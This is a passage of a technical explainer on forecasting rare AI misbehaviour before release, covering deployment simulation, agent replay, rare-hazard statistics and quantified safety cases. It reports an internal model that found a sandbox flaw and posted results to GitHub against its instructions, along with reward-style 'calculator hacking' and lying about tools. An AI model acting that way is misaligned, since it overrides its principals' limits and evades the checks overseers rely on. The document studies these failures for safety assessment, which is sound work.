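Under the scoring rule, forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating the rate they actually expect. If a rare behaviour has a real rate of r, a forecast of x times that rate has an expected loss about r(x − ln x − 1) higher than a perfect forecast.

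Because r multiplies the whole expression, common behaviours dominate the average. The forecast for extremism was 3.5 times too low and the one for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, yet the extremism error added only about a fortieth as much to the average. The rule also gives a larger loss for overestimates than for underestimates. The loss is 6.7r for a forecast ten times too high and 1.4r for one ten times too low, whereas the loss that Wu and Hilton used for rare outputs is larger for underestimates. A developer worried about rare, serious hazards should therefore score them separately, using a rule chosen before release.

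Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines. They report the results at each stage.

| Stage | Wins against previous rates | p | Wins against challenging prompts | p |
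|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team made the revised forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but only the first set existed in time to inform the release. Both corrections made the method look worse. The team made them after seeing the data, so it warns against treating the final 0.047 as a confirmed result.

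OpenAI was assessing its own method. It built the simulation, chose the categories, supplied the graders and holds the private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main comparison. Its willingness to publish unfavourable results is reassuring but doesn't replace an independent check.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate when model X replies to prefixes from conversations with model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4 → 5.2). After release, they could also calculate r(5.4 → 5.4), in which GPT-5.4 replies again to prefixes from its own real conversations. If r(5.4) is the real rate, then

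r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right is the prefix error, because its two terms differ only in the conversations. The second is the environment error, because its two terms differ only in the environment. If the prefixes double a forecast and the environment halves it, the errors cancel and the forecast will be right by luck.

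The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated replies through different software from the one that serves real users. It has since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website.

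The small prefix error is reassuring only for releases like these, where people used the new model much as they had used the old one. Even so, usage changed over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during that time. The team concludes that it should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

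A developer can't calculate r(5.4 → 5.4) before release, but it can run the same check on the model already in use. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, while the real rate was 56.0. If the environment biases both models' results by the same factor, multiplying GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 should correct the forecast. The result is 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the correction is unreliable, since across the nine disallowed-content categories it improves four forecasts, worsens three and barely changes the other two.

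### Finding behaviour that nobody was tracking

The audit in the third step matters because a developer can't forecast the rate of a behaviour it has not thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The team later ran its audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. By the zero-event formula, an audit that catches one case out of one could still miss up to 95% of cases.

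For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and its audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. At that rate, we would expect about 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The audit therefore supports the prediction only if it would detect any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and the team has little evidence that it would.

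### Replaying agents without letting them act

Replayed chats are hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Agent tasks are harder to replay because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model invent the tools' responses. They tested this with GPT-5.5 as the new model, on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. The simulator could see the original session, run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up responses to similar tool calls, and read from network services without changing anything on them.

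A separate model then judged which session in each pair was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misalignment were also close to the real ones. These results are good evidence that the environment error was small, but the team gives no real outcomes to compare with its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

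The simulator is also likely to be least reliable when the new model does something new, because the record of the original session helps only while the model follows a similar path. Read-only access to a server can show what it contains, but not how it would respond to an attack.

Suppose the company in the running example replays 1,000 past tasks, ten of which meet the precondition. The precondition occurs at its natural frequency, but the company still has to imitate the outside systems. If the agent causes damage in 5% of tasks that meet the precondition, as in the live suite, there is a 60% chance that it will cause no damage in any of the ten. That result would only put θ below 26%. If the imitation lowers the rate to 0.5%, as in the simulated suite, the company would have to replay about 20,000 past tasks to expect even one damaging action.

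### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have a developer's logs, so the team also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in a given category only 63.9% of the time.

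Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

These averages combine errors that differ greatly between kinds of behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to work as an agent, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations it used had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so such data provides little information about long tasks with many tools.

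Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, a tool that simulates high-stakes scenarios, the two methods gave almost identical rankings. Ordinary chats may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as poor refusals. In the second case, neither ranking would show which model is most likely to cause a catastrophe. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, which made it.

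### What replaying cannot reach

Some hazards are too rare for replay to detect reliably. If none of 100,000 replayed conversations contains the hazard, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 in 100,000. The test would have a 90% chance of missing a hazard that occurs once in a million conversations. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about three million conversations without the hazard. OpenAI states that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

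Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling with importance weights. For now, they leave tail risks to other tests. OpenAI also describes the method as a complement to red-teaming and adversarial tests.

Even a large sample covers only the kinds of use it comes from. The main study left out conversations with attached files, temporary chats, business accounts, use by OpenAI's staff, use through other companies' software, and conversations from anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people planning serious misuse avoid leaving records, they will be less common in the sample than in deployment. The coding-agent experiment covered some of this excluded use, but only by OpenAI's own staff.

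A replay also stops after one reply. Real users respond to what the model writes, learn what it can do, and change what they ask for. In the team's early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, possibly because a grader can recognise most of the 20 behaviours in a single reply. This finding is weaker evidence about hazards that develop over many exchanges, such as an attacker gradually working around a model's refusals.

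The hardest preconditions to replay are those that exist only because the new model is more capable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for long periods without supervision. In one exercise, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on the code-sharing site GitHub. A sandbox blocked access to outside systems. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

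A simulator that relied on earlier models' sessions would have had no record of that flaw, because none of those models had found it. In the company's terms, an open network path would have been absent from every log, so π would have appeared to be zero. OpenAI reports that its pre-release evaluations missed the unwanted behaviour it saw from this model, but does not say whether those evaluations included deployment simulation.

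OpenAI found the problems because only a limited group was using the model and their use was monitored. It then paused their access, built new tests from the incidents, and replayed some of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. New safeguards added for the replay caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

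## Allowing for doubt about the assumptions

The company's 18% chance of at least one damaging action depends on several assumptions. It counts each simulated run as a quarter of a real one, treats the deployment tasks as similar to the tested ones, and rules out the hazard in the other 990 tasks. The company isn't certain of any of these. It can include its doubt by reusing the identity that split the hazard by its precondition:

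P(H) = P(assumptions hold) × estimate + P(they fail) × risk if they fail

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this formula to scientific calculations of very unlikely catastrophes.

Suppose the company is 90% confident in its assumptions. Its main worry is that all its real runs were short, while the deployment tasks may take hours. If the agent behaves worse on long tasks, the engineers think θ would be 30%, and the chance of damage in ten such tasks would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The overall chance is then

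0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 97% ≈ 26%

More than a third of this estimate comes from the 10% doubt about the assumptions. The 30% figure for θ has to describe tasks unlike the tested ones, because two hazards in 43 runs would be very unlikely if θ were 30% on the tested tasks. Even a doubt of about 2% would raise the chance above the company's 20% limit.

### When the doubt is larger than the estimate

The smaller the calculated risk, the more the doubt matters. If a better set of tests had reduced the company's estimate from 18% to 0.01%, the same 10% doubt would still leave a 9.7% chance of damage, and further testing of the same kind would hardly change that.

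Ord and colleagues consider a report that estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. One in a thousand may be too low for the chance of a flaw. They cite a statistical model of medical journals which suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

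"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed on theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. OpenAI's false belief that its AI systems had no network access during testing was also an error in the model. Calculation errors are more mundane, like the two wrong entries in Yu and colleagues' table of unrefused requests.

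Some published risk estimates are so small that they are a poor guide to the real risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. For an earlier collider, physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year from an argument with about 30 steps. As Ord and colleagues point out, a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. The argument did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had run for five years. The corrected calculation gave a lower risk, so a flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the danger is real.

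When an estimate is close to zero, doubt about the assumptions will usually raise it, because almost any alternative is higher. Doubt could just as easily lower a middling estimate as raise it. The last term of the formula, the probability of a disaster if the safety argument fails, is a harder problem. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is. The company is better placed to find out, because it can run the agent on long tasks.

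### Using only beliefs that can be defended

Bayesian methods usually require a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible rate. An assessor may have grounds for only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand". The assessor then chooses the rest of the prior for mathematical convenience, and that choice can determine the answer when tests produce few failures or none. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers developed for safety-critical software, starts from the statements the assessor can defend and uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

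Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work out the simplest case. An expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure is at most y, and will say no more. The least favourable prior puts probability 1 − x on exactly y and the remaining x on certain failure, so the probability of failure is at most

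(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the risk set to 100% if the assumptions fail. If the company were 95% confident that the chance of a damaging action was at most 18%, the bound would be 22%.

The bound is too strict to be useful when it rests on prior beliefs alone. To treat one in a thousand as a safe figure for the failure probability, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the true probability was below one in 10,000. But a few successful trials lower the bound greatly, because they rule out a system that always fails. An expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.05% starts with a bound of 1.05%, which falls to 0.057% after 50 trials without a failure.

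Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extend the method to confidence in a limit on the failure rate. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence b that the rate r is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that r is below some less demanding limit p. They prove that the least favourable prior has just two possible rates, one that meets the goal and one that does not. After n trials without a failure, it gives

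P(r ≤ p) = b(1 − ε)ⁿ / [b(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The two rates are ε and a value just above p. A system that only just meets the goal is the least likely of those that meet it to produce a clean record, while a system that only just exceeds the limit is the most likely of those that exceed it to produce one. These two systems are therefore the hardest to tell apart by testing.

The example is a car that should be at least as safe as human drivers, with a goal of being 100 times safer. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how many miles the car would have to drive without a fatality to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

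| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Standard zero-event calculation | 275 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

The conservative method can require less testing than the standard one if the assessor can justify strong prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify confidence strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars.

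The company's requirements are less extreme. Suppose it retrains its agent and wants 95% confidence that the new θ is at most 2%, which would keep the chance of damage in ten tasks to about 18%. Its goal for θ is 0.1%. If it is 70% confident before testing that θ meets that goal, it needs 110 clean live runs, compared with 149 by the standard calculation. If it is only 10% confident, it needs 268.

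### Evidence from an earlier system or another setting

The company may also point out that the old agent worked safely for months, or that the new one has already worked safely for another customer. Engineers call this a "proven in use" argument. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts such evidence only from an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because a small change seldom makes a system much less reliable. They replace the all-or-nothing rule with a probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

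In one of their examples, a company has tested a driverless car in one city and wants to use it in another. It is 90% confident that the car meets its goal in each city, and somewhat confident that the second city is no more dangerous. With no evidence from the first city, it would need about 75 million miles without a fatality in the second. (The example rounds the human rate down slightly, so this is more than 69 million.) Their formulas give these requirements, in millions of miles:

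| Fatality-free miles in the first city | 80% confident the second is no worse | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 87 | 81 | 76 |
| 100 million | 88 | 44 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 97 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 188 | 112 | 0 |

At 80% confidence that the second city is no worse than the first, evidence from the first city never helps. There is a 10% chance that the car misses its goal in the second city and a 20% chance that the second city is worse. In the least favourable case, the car misses its goal in the second city only when it has done well in the first, so no amount of driving in the first would reveal the problem. At 95% confidence, there is only a 5% chance that the second city is worse, so at most half of the 10% can be hidden in this way, and driving in the first city can help to rule out the other half.

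The table also shows, oddly, that a small amount of old evidence slightly increases the requirement and that a huge amount can increase it a great deal. Both happen because the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out perverse possibilities, such as that a car which is almost perfect in one city must be slightly too dangerous in the other. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief.

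The reason for thinking that the new situation is no worse therefore matters most. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only in cases where the old one would have failed, which justifies very high confidence that it is no worse. A company that adds a filter to block some of its agent's actions might make this argument. The argument would be much harder to make for a retrained agent, which could behave worse on some tasks even if it was better on average. In either case, only past tasks in which the precondition held would count as evidence about θ.

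### Putting numbers on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It divides this main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves.

Barrett and colleagues took part of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. For this to happen, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and they must shut the system down within one more. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities to the evidence for each step and to the conditions under which that evidence would apply. Combining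 these probabilities gave confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in the three steps.

Multiplying the three confidence levels gives about 22%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which is valid however the claims depend on one another. Here the doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to more than 100%, so the method gives a confidence of zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven probabilities in this small part of the argument would have to be about 99.3%, and a complete safety case would have many more probabilities.

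These results come from invented inputs, so they show how the arithmetic behaves, not how safe any AI system is. Each additional uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence. Fifty independent claims at 99% each give only 61%, and an assessor who left half of them unstated would get a higher figure from a worse argument. Extra steps can make the risk look too small in a chain of events leading to harm, and can make the confidence look too small in an argument for safety.

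Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), its developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, no longer recommend adding the doubts or multiplying the confidences for general use, because both calculations give low values and largely ignore how the claims support the conclusion. They propose choosing a formula for each step of the argument. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the doubts add up to 45%, which leaves 55% confidence in the conclusion. Multiplying the confidences gives 61%, which is correct if all three claims must be true and are independent. If the claims are independent ways of ruling out the same problems, so that a problem has to escape all three, the result is 99.7%.

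Bloomfield and Rushby keep the 22% for the seven-day shutdown. Each step depends on the success of the one before, and the original estimates were already conditional on that success, so multiplying them is correct. The low result in this case comes from the inputs.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach can still mislead. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. This is less than testing gave alone, so the extra evidence appears to make the program less trustworthy. If the only doubt is about independence, Ord and colleagues' formula gives a more sensible answer. Testing still provides 95% even if the analysis adds nothing,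 so the total is at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Many practitioners distrust attempts to quantify confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed the practice negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that numbers can do harm, and give the example of the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on risk estimates that left out much of the engineers' uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby still think the numbers are useful for finding the weakest part of an argument and comparing ways to improve it.

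### Do worst-case priors condemn every system?

An assessor who always assumes the worst may never approve anything. The least favourable priors can also look absurd. For example, to show that Zhao and colleagues' car has fewer than 0.41 fatal events per 100 million miles, given 90% prior confidence that it meets this goal, their formula requires about 186 million miles without a fatality. A single fatality raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles.

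The jump comes from a seemingly harmless assumption. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the car's fatality rate cannot be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. With a minimum this low, any car that meets the goal can be almost perfect under the least favourable prior. Such a car would almost never have a fatality, so one fatality is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the assessor could defend a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰ instead, 1.1 billion miles would be enough.

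Salako and colleagues defend the method by arguing that when the least favourable prior looks absurd, the assessor may have forgotten to state something they know or made a mistake. The prior may also be an extreme version of a plausible possibility, in which case disliking the conclusion is no reason to reject it. The assessor can examine the prior to see which belief to defend next. In another example, from Bishop and colleagues, no number of successful trials can reduce the bound below the expert's original figure of 0.05% under the first set of beliefs. If the expert can also defend a 10% chance that the software has no faults, the bound can keep falling towards zero.

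This is a good reason to calculate the worst case, but a weaker reason to base every decision on it. The evidence that would change the result may be impossible to collect, as with many of the mileages above. An assessor who knows which extra belief would lead to approval may also be tempted to adopt it. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose beliefs for the results they give. So the company should write down what it believes, and why, before it sees what those beliefs imply.

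### Reporting the result

The people who decide whether to deploy the agent need a range for the risk, the assumption that affects it most, and the test that would narrow it most. A claim that the agent "poses no risk" would help them little, because nobody could have much confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can often support a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of a given loss, with greater confidence.

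The company could write:

The chance of at least one damaging action in 1,000 tasks is about 26%, but it could be from just under 20% to 47%, depending on how much weight the simulated runs deserve. These figures allow for a 10% chance that the agent is much more dangerous on long tasks, which the live tests did not cover. Ten live runs on long tasks would reduce the uncertainty most.

The company can choose the test by comparing how different results would change the estimate. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking doubts by how much they affect confidence in the main claim, how likely they are to be justified, and how much work they would take to resolve. Doubt about long tasks is a high priority on all three criteria, partly because ten runs could nearly resolve it.

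| Further test | Result | New chance of damage in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 40 live runs on short tasks | No hazards | 23% |
| 10 live runs on long tasks | No hazards | 18% |
| 10 live runs on long tasks | One hazard | 28% |
| 10 live runs on long tasks | Two hazards | 67% |

These figures count each simulated run as a quarter of a real one. If θ were 30% on long tasks, the chance of ten clean runs would be only 3%, so that result would reduce the 10% doubt to about 0.4%. Forty clean runs on short tasks would lower the main estimate further but leave the doubt unchanged, and the company would still be above its 20% limit. Another 400 simulated runs on short tasks would have the same drawback.

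The report should also list the assumptions that these tests do not check. The most important is that the hazard cannot occur in the other 990 tasks. If each of those tasks had even a 0.1% chance of a damaging action, they alone would give a 63% chance of at least one.
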